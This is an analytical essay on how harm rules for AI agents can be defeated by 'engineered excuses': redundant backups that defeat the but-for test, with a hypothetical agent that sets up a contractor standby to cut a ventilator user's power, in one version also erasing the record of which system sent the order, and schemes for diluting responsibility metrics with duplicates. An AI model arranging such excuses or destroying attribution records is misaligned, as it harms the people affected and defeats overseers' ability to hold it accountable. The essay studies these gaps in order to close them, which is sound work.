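# Telling engineered excuses from honest redundancy in harm rules for AI

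## How a backup can defeat a rule against causing harm

A harm rule forbids an AI system to cause a specified kind of harm, such as a death or the loss of someone's savings. A developer can put such a rule into a model's training or instructions, and a legislature can put one into law. Either way, someone must define "cause." The usual definition is the but-for test, under which an act counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. The test is usually easy to apply, but it gives odd results when a backup component was ready to do the same thing, and well-made technical systems have many such backups.

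Engineers make systems fault-tolerant through redundancy, adding duplicate or standby components that keep a system working when one part fails. But a person or an AI agent (a model that acts through software over many steps) can use the same design to cause harm without being held responsible. An arrangement made for that purpose is an engineered excuse. The problem is to write a harm rule that penalizes engineered excuses but not honest redundancy.

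### Harms that would have happened anyway

Lawyers knew about the gap in the but-for test long before AI agents existed. The encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law* gives the standard case, in which two hunters, acting independently, shoot a third through the heart at the same moment. The victim would have died even if only one of them had fired, so by the but-for test neither hunter caused the death. This is overdetermination, where two or more causes operate at once and each is enough to produce the harm. In preemption, one cause produces the harm while a backup that would have produced it goes unused. The but-for test fails there too, because the harm would have happened anyway. Legal theorists have proposed refined definitions of cause that count both hunters as causes, and the next section discusses them.

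Courts go on using the but-for test despite a known hole in it. *Causation in the Law* distinguishes two ways of understanding the test. It may be a criterion, part of what causing something is, or only a diagnostic proxy, as spots help a doctor recognize an illness that does not consist in having spots. As a proxy, the test serves the law well from day to day, since hunters seldom fire at the same instant. But that defence assumes that nobody is manipulating what the test measures. If a patient could suppress the spots at will and had a reason to, a diagnosis based on them would be worthless. An AI agent that helps to design the system it works in, and knows which test its overseers will apply, is rather like that patient.

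*Overdetermined Atrocities* (Stewart 2012), a study of international criminal law, uses as its leading example a firing squad of eight soldiers who all shoot at once. Each can say afterwards that the prisoner would have died without him, and Stewart holds that armies designed the squad so that each could say it. If he is right, the squad's redundancy is an engineered excuse. Redundancy can also arise without being designed as an excuse. Stewart cites the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, where an estimated 8,000 airmen flew more than 1,000 sorties and hardly any one of them made a difference to the firestorm.

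Defendants have also argued from preemption. The International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese warlord Thomas Lubanga in 2012 of recruiting and using child soldiers. His counsel had argued that Lubanga's role determined nothing, because the soldiers who made him their leader did not need him. One reply, which Stewart sets out, is that Lubanga did commit the crimes, and that whether another commander would have taken his place is speculation. Stewart warns that the line between the two kinds of case is harder to justify than it looks. The reply is much weaker, and the excuse stronger, when the substitute is software, because anyone who can read a standby server's configuration can work out what it would have done, and can usually run it to check.

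Viktor Bout, an arms dealer who sold weapons into the Angolan civil war, later explained himself by saying, "If I didn't do it, someone else would." Stewart finds this hard to contradict, given the world market in weapons. But Bout's substitutes were already in business, and he did not hire a rival to deliver the guns if his own plane failed to land. An AI agent that controls its own infrastructure can arrange that kind of backup in a few lines of configuration.

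### What redundancy is for

A rule that treated every backup as suspect would be a bad rule, and a little arithmetic shows how bad. Suppose a machine sends orders of some kind. In 1 case out of 100 it fails to send an order it should have sent, and in 1 case out of 100 it sends an order it should not have sent. (The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that machines fail independently of one another.)

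The simplest remedy is to run two machines at once, each sending every order, and have the receiver act on whichever order arrives. An order then goes missing only if both machines fail, which happens in 1 case out of 10,000. If one machine fails, service continues without a gap, and nothing has to detect the failure. However, either machine can send an unwanted order by itself, so unwanted orders roughly double, to just under 2 in 100. When both machines work, which is nearly always, the result is also overdetermined, because either order would have been enough by itself.

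With a standby, one machine does the work while another waits and takes over if the first stops responding. If the takeover always works, the rate of missing orders again drops to 1 in 10,000. If the standby detects only 95 per cent of failures, the rate is about 6 in 10,000, still far better than a single machine. Because the standby seldom acts, it adds few unwanted orders. It protects against crashes and lost connections, but it adds some delay and depends on whatever detects the failure. It doesn't help when the first machine keeps running but makes errors. A standby that stays idle while the first machine acts is an example of what the literature on causation calls preemption.

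Two-out-of-three voting protects against a machine that is running but wrong. Three machines each reach a decision, and the system acts only when at least two agree. If each machine errs independently with probability p, the system errs with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 3 in 10,000 when p = 0.01. This holds for both missing and unwanted orders, which is why designers favour voting where a false action is as dangerous as a missed one. Under the but-for test, each vote for an action makes a difference if the machines split two to one, but none does if they are unanimous. Stewart describes the same effect on a company board of fifteen. If the board resolves by eight votes to seven to assist a crime, each of the eight made a difference, but with any larger majority none of them did. The but-for test would therefore count no director as a wrongdoer when more of them backed the crime.

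These calculations depend heavily on the assumption that the backup and the original fail independently. Two copies of one program on one server share their bugs and their power supply, so they tend to fail together. A careful engineer therefore puts the backup on other hardware and, where possible, with another company, but someone who wanted another company's name on the order would do the same.

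### The standby example

An electricity supplier uses an AI agent to send disconnection orders to the system that controls its customers' meters. The agent arranges for a contractor's system to watch for these orders and send any that don't arrive in time. The agent then orders the disconnection of a household where someone depends on a ventilator. The order arrives, the power goes off and the ventilator stops. The contractor's system detects that the order has arrived, so it doesn't send it again.

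The supplier's harm rule forbids the agent to cause such a loss of power, and the rule uses the but-for test. The agent's defence then runs as follows:

1. An act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it.
2. Had the agent held back its order, the standby would have sent it.
3. In that case the household would have lost its power all the same.
4. Therefore the agent's order did not cause the loss of power.

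The argument is valid, and the wiring makes the second and third steps true. The standby acts whenever no order arrives, whether the agent crashed or deliberately withheld it. Arranging the standby made no difference either. Because the agent sent the order, the standby never acted, and the household would have lost power even without the arrangement. The household would have kept its power if the agent had done neither, but a but-for test that considers one act at a time misses this combined effect.

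So far nothing has been said about why the standby exists. There are three versions of the story.

In version A, the supplier's servers had crashed several times and orders had gone missing. The agent added the standby to prevent more missing orders, without considering responsibility.

Version B has an identical setup, with the same contractor, waiting time and response to every possible input, but the agent added the standby because it defeats the but-for test. The servers may never have crashed, or they may have crashed and the agent did not care.

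Version C is like B, except that the agent also erases the record of which system sent the order. This undermines attribution, the ability to establish which agent or component produced an outcome and hold it responsible. The agent has already defeated the but-for test, but its overseers may use a better definition of cause, under which the system that actually sent the order is the cause regardless of any backup. Erasing the record keeps them from applying that definition, because they can't tell which system sent the order.

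Version C is easier to write a rule for than A or B. The standby works equally well with or without the record, and engineers who wanted to stop the crashes would want to know when the backup had stepped in, so a rule can require the record and leave the standby alone. No similar requirement could tell A and B apart, even if an inspector had complete access to both, because they have the same wiring and respond identically to every input.

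### What the developers' rules say

Neither of the two developers' documents considered here adopts a bare but-for test. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, dated January 2026, sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, and the company uses it in training them. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude’s new constitution*, is dated 22 January. The web edition of the constitution, as it stood on 2 June 2026, has the same wording on the points that matter here.

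Anthropic lists considerations that affect how much weight Claude should give to a potential harm, including its probability, severity and breadth, whether there was consent, and Claude's degree of responsibility. The list also includes "the counterfactual impact of Claude's actions", illustrated by a request for freely available information. Another consideration is whether Claude is the proximate cause, meaning that it did the harm directly rather than helping a human who did it, though being a distal, or more distant, cause is also "not good". Because counterfactual impact is only one of several considerations, a Claude model in the agent's position could not conclude that an action was permitted just because the harm would have happened anyway. In all three versions the agent sent the order itself, so the consideration about proximate cause counts fully against it.

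The item on counterfactual impact still allows a discount, because it does not distinguish between a substitute that Claude finds and one that Claude makes. On a literal reading, version B earns the same reduction as version A. But the item's illustration concerns information that was freely available before Claude came along, which is Bout's situation and not the agent's. Other passages also count against the literal reading. Anthropic writes that it would be out of character for Claude to provide step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home without hesitation, even if the user could get them elsewhere. The company also wants Claude to treat its responses as policies, by imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message, partly because users may split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. Arranging the standby and then sending the order would split a task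 in the same way, except that the model would be doing the splitting. Version C also conflicts with the honesty rules, which say Claude should never try to create false impressions "whether through actions" or words.

Anthropic says little about subagents, the further AI instances that a model can direct. When one instance of Claude directs others, it acts as their operator or user, the roles normally held by the businesses and people who give Claude its instructions, and it treats whatever the subagents send back as information rather than commands. By accepting Anthropic's usage policies, operators take on responsibility for appropriate use of Claude on their platforms. One could argue from this that a directing instance is responsible for what its subagents do, but the passage on subagents covers only who instructs whom. The contractor's system is even harder to classify. Anthropic generally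 treats direct harms as worse than harms that occur through the free actions of a third party. If the agent stayed silent and the standby sent the order, the harm would pass through a third party's equipment without anyone at the contractor freely deciding anything, and it is not obvious which kind of harm this would be.

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025), a model should instead follow instructions even where doing so might cause harm, unless they fall into specific categories that require refusal or a safe partial answer. For harm that comes from the model's own errors, the remedies include controlling side effects, staying within bounds and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that a model working as an agent should fill in missing details by itself "while carefully controlling real-world side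 effects". None of these provisions depends on whether the harm would have happened anyway, so the agent's four-step argument does not apply to them. A standby that can cut off a household is a real-world side effect no matter whose system sends the order. But that is true in both version A and version B, so an instruction to control side effects does not by itself distinguish them.

### Two errors

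A rule can go wrong here by excusing B. The standby then counts as a reason why the agent did not cause the loss of power, so any agent that can arrange a backup can escape the rule. Arranging one takes little effort, and the exemption covers every harm that a second system could be set up to do.

A test can also produce a false positive by wrongly classing an honest design, such as version A, as an engineered excuse. The agent in version A did send an order that stopped a ventilator, and it may well have to answer for that, but it would be a mistake to hold the standby against it. Designers who expect that treatment will remove their standbys, and on the figures used above, missing orders would rise from 1 in 10,000 back to 1 in 100. How often a test would make this mistake depends on how rare engineered excuses are among honest backups. That calculation comes later.

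A test based only on a backup's wiring must make one of these errors. A and B have the same wiring, so the test gives both the same verdict, however thorough the engineering analysis. A verdict of "excuse" would be wrong about A, and "honest" would be wrong about B. The rule must either hold the agent responsible for the order it sent, without judging the backup, or consider something outside the wiring, such as why the agent added the standby, what the agent knew at the time, or whether the supplier needed a standby.

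## Causal tests that leave motive out

One reply to the agent's four-step argument is that its first step is false. The but-for test is a poor definition of cause, and under a good definition the agent's order caused the loss of power even if a standby would have caused it anyway. If the harm rule used a good definition, the standby would not excuse the agent. Agents would then have no reason to engineer an excuse, and nobody would need to find out why a standby was there. Such a rule would be useful because motive is hard to prove.

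The proposal mostly works for the order the agent sent, although several of the available definitions leave the same gap in other cases. It does not settle whether the agent was wrong to add the standby.

### Testing the two steps together

The agent in the standby example took two steps. It set up the standby, and it sent the order. Four combinations were open to it:

| Agent sets up the standby | Agent sends the order | Whose order cuts the power | Household loses power |
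|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nobody's | No |
| No | Yes | The agent's | Yes |
| Yes | No | The contractor's | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | The agent's | Yes |

The agent did both. Neither step alone is a but-for cause of the loss, but the two together are.

In the table, an agent that only sends the order fails the but-for test, and so does an agent that only sets up the standby and lets it act. An agent that takes both steps passes, so a rule that tests one act at a time is more lenient towards an agent that does more.

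The simplest repair is to apply the but-for test to the agent's whole course of conduct, comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done none of it. This also works for version C, despite the erased record, because the overseers only need to know that the agent arranged the standby, not which system sent the order.

Someone still has to decide which acts belong to one course of conduct. If the agent set up the standby in January and sent the order in November, after a ventilator patient had moved in, treating the two acts as one course of conduct is hard to justify. A narrower comparison, limited to November, may give the same answer. If the agent still controlled the standby then, it could have withheld its order and told the contractor's system to stand down.

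A standby is harder to deal with when somebody else set it up, such as the supplier's engineers or a second agent working with the first. The agent's whole course of conduct is then just the order, and the household would have lost its power even without that order. The rule needs a different definition of cause to hold the agent responsible.

### Necessary elements and actual causes

One such definition is the NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set), which the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described and the tort scholar Richard Wright developed. The computer scientist Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, states roughly that an act is a cause if it belongs to a set of events that actually happened and were together enough to produce the harm, and the rest of the set would not be enough without it. An act can therefore be a cause even if the harm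 would have happened without it.

The agent's order and a working meter are together enough to cut the power, but a working meter alone is not. The order is therefore a cause, no matter who set up the standby.

The test is less clear about the set-up. With the standby in place, the household loses its power whether or not the agent sends anything, so the standby and a working meter also look like a sufficient set. If they are, the agent in version A caused the loss in two ways, one of them through a backup that never acted. Halpern finds the same problem in one of Wright's examples. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. Wright answers that the poison was a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that the poisoning and the drinking are just as sufficient without that condition, since Pamela ends up dead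 either way. He concludes that the NESS test badly needs a definition of "sufficient".

Halpern and Judea Pearl, another computer scientist, avoid the problem by writing down a model first. A model lists variables, with an equation for each that fixes its value from the values of others. The standby example needs four variables (set-up, order, contractor and loss), each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

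- contractor = 1 if set-up = 1 and order = 0
- loss = 1 if order = 1 or contractor = 1

In the actual case, set-up, order and loss all equal 1, and contractor equals 0. Leaving out some technicalities, an act is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

1. The act and the harm both happened.
2. Under some contingency, meaning some setting of the variables off the path from act to harm, the harm happens with the act and does not happen without it. With the act in place, the harm must also still follow when variables on the path keep their actual values.
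3. The act contains nothing superfluous. "Sent the order and noted the time" is not a cause if sending the order was enough.

To test whether the order is a cause, suppose the agent never set up a standby. The household then loses power if the agent sends the order and keeps it otherwise. Holding the contractor variable at its actual value of 0 changes nothing, because the order still cuts the power. The order is therefore an actual cause.

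To test whether the set-up is a cause, we can consider the contingency in which the agent sends no order. The household then loses power if the standby is there and keeps it otherwise. But the contractor's system did not actually send anything. If we hold the contractor at 0 and the agent sends no order, the power stays on even with the standby there. The second condition fails, so the set-up is not a cause. Halpern's illustration has the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first, so her throw is a cause of the shattering and his is not.

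These verdicts sensibly hold the agent responsible for its order and nobody responsible for a standby that never acted. But they depend on the model including the right variables. If it leaves out the contractor, the loss happens whenever either the set-up or the order does, so the two steps are symmetrical and both count as causes. Halpern argues more generally that a model can show which of two potential causes produced an outcome only if it includes a variable whose value differs between the two possibilities, much as a court might look at which side a bullet entered from. In the standby example, the contractor variable differs in this way, and the evidence for its value is the record that the agent in version C erases.

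Halpern regards this dependence on the model as an advantage, because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model describes the world better. The dependence is more worrying in a harm rule, because an agent that builds a system also shapes the facts the model must describe. In another example Halpern takes from Wright, one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 units are enough to cause injury. If the first defendant can discharge only 0 or 15 units, the second defendant's discharge is not a cause, because it never makes a difference, but it is a cause if the first can also discharge 4. Someone who wanted to protect the second defendant could therefore fit the first defendant's pipe with an on-off switch that allows only 0 or 15 units.

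A later refinement of the definition could restore the agent's excuse. Halpern describes a bodyguard who puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. The definition above counts the antidote as a cause of the drinker's survival, which seems wrong. To avoid this result, the refined definition admits only contingencies at least as normal as what actually happened.

Suppose that every electricity supplier runs a standby. To show that the order was a cause, a modeller must imagine a world without the order in which the standby is missing or fails. That world is more normal than the actual one because nobody orders a ventilator patient's disconnection, but less normal because the standby doesn't work. If the modeller treats the two worlds as incomparable, as Halpern does in the bodyguard case, the test excludes the imagined world and the order no longer counts as a cause. A different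 ranking would avoid this, but Halpern worries that a modeller can defeat any causal claim by choosing the ranking. For a harm rule, the unrefined definition seems safer, even though it gets the bodyguard case wrong.

### Dividing responsibility among duplicates

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern treat actual causation as a matter of degree. An act's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 0 if it is not a cause and 1/(k+1) if it is, where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch, making the result 6–5, before any one of the remaining votes for the winner is decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1.

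Suppose several machines send the same disconnection order at once and any one order is enough. With two machines, one order must be withheld before the other makes a difference, so each machine has a degree of 1/2. With ten machines each has 1/10, and with a hundred each has 1/100. If a rule forbade any degree above 1/10, an agent could comply by adding nine duplicates. Halpern mentions a possible alternative formula, 1/2ᵏ, where k is the number of other orders that must be withheld. Under it, each of ten machines would have a degree of 1/512.

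Chockler and Halpern treat the dilution as useful because the same number measures fault tolerance. They write that no component in a fault-tolerant system should have a high degree of responsibility for the outcome. In their example, a degree of 1/3 means the system can survive two simultaneous failures. The honest engineer and the evader are therefore both trying to lower this number.

When there is a standby, the degree of responsibility depends on which contingencies the model allows. If the model holds the contractor's actual silence fixed, the agent's order is already decisive and has a degree of 1, however many standbys are waiting. But this requires imagining a standby that doesn't act when it should, and Chockler and Halpern consider excluding such contingencies as unreasonable. With those contingencies excluded, the order becomes decisive only once the standby is removed, so k is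 1 and the degree is 1/2.

One way to stop the dilution is to group duplicates by who controls them. Halpern discusses an election in which one voter casts 8 votes as a block and another casts 3. If both support the winner, the first voter has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the second is not a cause at all. An agent that runs ten machines is like a voter with a block of ten votes. This too is a test of the whole course of conduct, and it too fails when the machines belong to different owners.

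The other approach is to hold each wrongdoer fully responsible. Chockler and Halpern point out that in American tort law, a defendant's responsibility does not shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment and Billy has no money, the bottle's owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy. They also suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure, which seems right. Criticality is useful to an engineer assessing a system's robustness, but a harm rule that used it to set penalties would let an agent reduce its penalty by adding duplicate causes.

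Their degree of blame accounts for uncertainty by taking an agent's expected degree of responsibility across the situations it considers possible. Suppose a firing squad has ten marksmen, one rifle has a live bullet, the rest have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The man with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks the ten rifles are equally likely to be the live one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. In Stewart's squad of eight, if all the rifles are loaded and any one shot would kill, each soldier has a degree of responsibility of 1/8. The two fractions are close, although the first reflects the marksmen's ignorance and the second reflects the redundant shots.

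Suppose the agent thinks its standby would work 95 per cent of the time, and the model excludes unreasonable contingencies. The order then has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 if the standby would have worked and 1 if it would have failed. The agent's degree of blame is 0.95 × 1/2 + 0.05 × 1, or 0.525. A perfect standby would lower it to 0.5. Choosing a more reliable standby therefore reduces the agent's blame slightly, and by the same amount in versions A and B, because the calculation includes what the agent believed about the standby but not why it wanted one. Chockler and Halpern left intentions out by design, and they say that capturing them would require a more detailed model of motivation and preferences.

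### When the steps belong to different agents

Two agents could split the steps, with one setting up the standby and the other sending the order. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) addresses this kind of case. It starts from an earlier measure by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which compares an agent's action with its alternatives. Blame rises the more the action raised the chance of the outcome, and falls if the alternative was burdensome. Like the but-for test, this measure fails when other agents would have produced the outcome anyway. In the paper's example, 100 fishermen live by a lake, and the fish will die out if at least 10 of the fishermen overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, so each does too, and the measure gives each a blameworthiness close to 0.

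Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assess the group first. A group is blameworthy to the extent that its members could have made the outcome less likely by coordinating, without unacceptable sacrifice. A group of fishermen with no common language bears little blame, but it would bear a lot if its members could easily have agreed on fines. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory that gives each member their average contribution over all the orders in which the group could assemble.

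Suppose the two agents could have coordinated at no cost. Neither could have kept the power on alone, but together they could, so the group's blameworthiness is 1. The agent who joins second adds all of it, and each agent is second in one of the two possible orders, so each has a share of 1/2. A but-for test of each agent's own conduct would have excused both. But the shares must add up to the group's total, so a larger group again means smaller shares, at most 1/100 each for a hundred identical fishermen.

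The model also allows only one action per agent, and Friedenberg and Halpern leave sequences of actions to future work. It therefore doesn't directly cover the original example, where one agent takes two steps. One could treat the four rows of the table as four options in a single choice. Taking neither step is then one of the options, and if it requires no sacrifice from the agent, the agent's blameworthiness is 1.

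In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) holds an agent responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed that it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. Accounts differ on what this last condition, known as the epistemic condition, requires. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, whose account Beckers builds on, require an agent to minimize the probability that it causes the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the probability of the outcome itself instead. Beckers requires the agent to minimize the probability of the outcome first and then, if possible, the probability of causing it.

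The ranking matters for engineered excuses. Suppose a job carries a 1 per cent risk of cutting off a patient if the agent does it, and a 2 per cent risk if a contractor does. An agent that cared only about not being the direct cause would hand the job over. Under Beckers's condition, it should keep the job because that is safer for the patient.

Suppose that the standby is infallible and the household will lose its power whatever the agent does. The first requirement then gives no guidance. The second counts against sending the order, provided that withholding it would not also count as causing the loss, so a perfect backup doesn't excuse the sender. But the condition concerns what the agent believes about the outcome and its own part in causing it. If those beliefs are the same in versions A and B, the condition gives the same verdict in both.

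Beckers also suggests that designers could build such a definition into an AI system by requiring it to try to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes. This makes any gap in the definition more dangerous. A system that tried to keep its degree of responsibility low, as measured by 1/(k+1), would have a standing reason to add duplicates.

A recent metric for robots and vehicles has a gap of this kind. In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues measure how much one agent's move reduces another's collision-free options, compared with the move people would normally expect. In their main example, a robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path removes 30 per cent of the pedestrian's options and scores 0.3.

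In another case, two agents accelerate from rest towards a third that stands between them. The agent in the middle has no safe move left, yet each of the other two scores 0, because the collision would still have happened if that agent alone had stayed where it was. George and colleagues concede this, explaining that the metric covers individuals, and recommend measures of group responsibility for such cases. But they also propose the metric as a guide for agents planning their next move. If two robots planned by it alone, and each expected the other to close in, each would score 0 for closing in as well.

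### Whether the standby was wrong

A harm rule can avoid most of these gaps if it counts whoever sent the order as a cause, tests an agent's own acts together, and does not divide the charge by the number of duplicates. Such a rule correctly holds the agent responsible for the loss of power in both A and B. Defenders of the purely causal approach can add that an agent in B would then have wasted its effort, so its motive no longer matters.

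That defence assumes that every overseer uses the better rule. Courts still use the but-for test in ordinary cases, and an agent that answers to several overseers can design for the weakest test among them. The motive also matters beyond the one harm. The agents in versions A and B both sent an order they should not have sent, but the one in version B also tried to disable the rule. The agent's supplier would want to know that before giving it control of anything else.

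None of the causal tests can supply that information. A and B have the same equations, so the actual causation test does not count the set-up as a cause in either, and the cruder model without a contractor variable counts it as a cause in both. Adding the agent's beliefs about what will happen does not distinguish them if both agents expect the same outcome. Another test is whether the agent should have foreseen the harm when it installed the standby, but an engineer who was honest and careless could fail that too.

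These tests also work only after a harm has happened. Suppose the agent in version B has set up its standby but has not yet sent an order against anyone on a ventilator. An overseer who discovers the arrangement then has no loss of power to trace, and must decide on other grounds whether the agent did wrong by setting it up.

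## Tests of purpose: why the redundancy was added

An overseer who discovers version B's standby before any household has lost power can still ask why the agent added it. Redundancy fails a purpose test only if someone added it to escape responsibility. Such a test can separate versions A and B because the agent's reason is the one thing that must differ between them. But a harm rule would need a definition of purpose that applies to software and that someone could check. It would also have to specify which outcome the agent must have wanted, and the harm itself is a bad choice, though the obvious one.

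### What it takes to intend an outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as intending to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. She would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would not light the fire if he were guaranteed the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but does not intend to destroy the car.

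The definition needs a list of the agent's options, the agent's beliefs about where each one leads, and the value the agent puts on each result. It does not mention consciousness, which lawyers may find less strange than it sounds. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent was never simply a report on inner mental states, and that courts routinely infer or impute it to allocate blame and manage risk.

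This first version fails when an agent has several reasons. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax. No single benefit would persuade her to give, but two might, so if one is guaranteed, the other two may still lead her to donate. Ward and colleagues therefore allow sets of outcomes. Alice intends an outcome if it belongs to a set that, when guaranteed as a whole, would make keeping her money just as good as donating it.

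By itself, this change allows irrelevant items into the set. For example, donating also puts Alice on the charity's mailing list, and adding the newsletter to the set would not break the guarantee. The definition therefore requires the set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would provide the same guarantee. This excludes the newsletter, because the guarantee holds without it.

A final refinement limits the guarantee to particular circumstances. For example, a spy sends signals that lead enemy submarines into a minefield. The spy intends them to go there when the signal arrives, but not when the signal is lost and a submarine heads that way at random.

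### Four standbys

Suppose a standby uses resources worth 2 to the agent, saves it s by preventing outages, and is worth q as an excuse. The units are arbitrary, the values add up, and q already allows for the chance that the agent will never need the excuse. Having no standby is worth 0, so the agent adds one if s + q − 2 is greater than 0.

To find out what the agent intends, we compare the value of having the standby, s + q − 2, with the value of getting one or both of its benefits without it. The value without the standby is s if orders stop going missing for another reason, q if the agent has an excuse anyway, and s + q if both are true.

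In case 1, s = 5 and q = 0.5, so the standby is worth 5 + 0.5 − 2 = 3.5. If the agent were guaranteed reliability anyway, it would have 5 without a standby, which is more than 3.5, so it would not add one. If it were guaranteed only the excuse, it would have 0.5 without a standby, so it would still add one. Guaranteeing both benefits gives 5.5, but that set is not minimal because reliability is enough by itself. The agent therefore intends only reliability.

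In case 2, s = 1 and q = 10, and the standby is worth 9. Without a standby, guaranteed reliability would give the agent only 1, but a guaranteed excuse would give it 10, so the agent intends only the excuse.

In case 3, s and q are both 1.5, and the standby is worth 1. Either guarantee gives the agent 1.5 without a standby, so each benefit forms a minimal set by itself and the agent intends both. It also needs both, since one benefit alone is worth less than the cost of 2.

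In case 4, the standby is worth 13. Guaranteed reliability gives s = 5 and a guaranteed excuse gives q = 10, so neither alone reaches 13, but together they give 15. The pair is the smallest set that works, so the agent again intends both.

| Case | s | q | Value of the standby (s + q − 2) | What the agent intends | Value without the excuse (s − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | Reliability | 3 |
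| 2 | 1 | 10 | 9 | The excuse | −1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Both | −0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 13 | Both | 3 |

The last column gives the result of a simple excuse-removal test, which checks whether an agent would still choose a design if it no longer provided an excuse. The agents in cases 2 and 3 would give up the standby. Those in cases 1 and 4 would keep it, each with a gain of 3, so the test cannot distinguish between them. The agent in case 4 therefore passes, even though it valued the excuse twice as highly as the reliability.

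The problem would remain with different numbers. Taking the excuse away from the standby, or giving the agent the excuse whether or not it adds a standby, makes the excuse irrelevant to the choice. If values are additive, either change leaves the same difference of s − 2 between the two options. The simple excuse-removal test is therefore equivalent to the first version of the definition, applied to the excuse alone, and it misses some of the mixed cases that the sets were meant to catch.

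### The choice of alternatives

The definition develops an earlier one in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which also describes the problem in case 4. In the paper's example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, and he values the two deaths equally. Either death would be reason enough to plant the bomb, so he would still plant it if the other were certain anyway. A naive definition therefore implies that he intended neither.

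Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first identify the variables an agent wants to affect, using a guarantee and a minimal set as above. They then say that the agent intends whichever possible value of those variables it likes best. Ward and colleagues reject this second step. They imagine a recommender system that earns a reward when a user watches, and earns the most when the user falls asleep with the app running. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the system intends the user to watch only in the case where the user is asleep, which it cannot influence. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the opposite, more sensible answer.

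Both definitions depend on which alternatives the modeller compares with the action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both results, but if it is a second job that pays the same and would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress her.

The choice of alternative can also change the verdict on a standby. Suppose that, for the same cost of 2, the agent could have built a standby that stands down whenever the agent reports that it is withholding an order on purpose. That design prevents outages but provides no excuse, so it is worth s − 2. If the excuse were guaranteed, it would be worth s + q − 2, the same as the design the agent chose. If this is the alternative, the agent intends only the excuse in all four cases, including case 1.

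That verdict is reasonable if the designer considered the other design and rejected it, but harsh if the designer never thought of it. A purpose test should therefore compare a design only with alternatives the designer considered. Whether the designer should have thought of a better one is a separate question.

### Four kinds of intent from criminal law

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) uses criminal law to define several kinds of intent that a court might look for in software. Not all of them suit a test for engineered excuses.

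An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted differently, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it. The aim may be explicit, or it may be implicit if the agent had an alternative that was less likely to bring the result about. The implicit version makes intent much easier to prove, and Ashton defends it as a reflection of what courts do when they cannot directly observe a defendant's thoughts. But a purpose test for engineered excuses must require an explicit aim. Leaving out a standby is always less likely to create an excuse than adding one, so under the implicit version any honest designer who foresaw the excuse would count as aiming at it.

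Means-end intent covers the steps an agent must take to reach its goal. An English court held that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official, whatever his further reasons. Similarly, the agent in version B could not defend itself by arguing that its goal was to recover unpaid bills and that the excuse was only a way to avoid a penalty.

Oblique intent covers side effects that the agent knows are almost certain. The standard example is an aircraft owner who blows up the plane for the insurance money and claims not to have wanted anyone to die. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intent to this case. The payout is worth 100 to the owner, going shopping instead is worth 1, and the deaths have a negative value. If the payout were guaranteed, the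 owner would go shopping, so the payout is the reason for the bombing and the definition counts the deaths as unintended.

The law does not accept that excuse, so Ashton adds a second definition. Under it, an agent obliquely intends a side effect if its probability exceeds a threshold, given either the action or the success of the agent's plan. The passengers' deaths meet this condition even if the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, because the passengers die if the plan succeeds.

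Oblique intent would be a poor test of a backup. Whenever a standby like the agent's would work, it also defeats the but-for test, so even an honest agent in version A would obliquely intend the excuse unless it didn't understand this.

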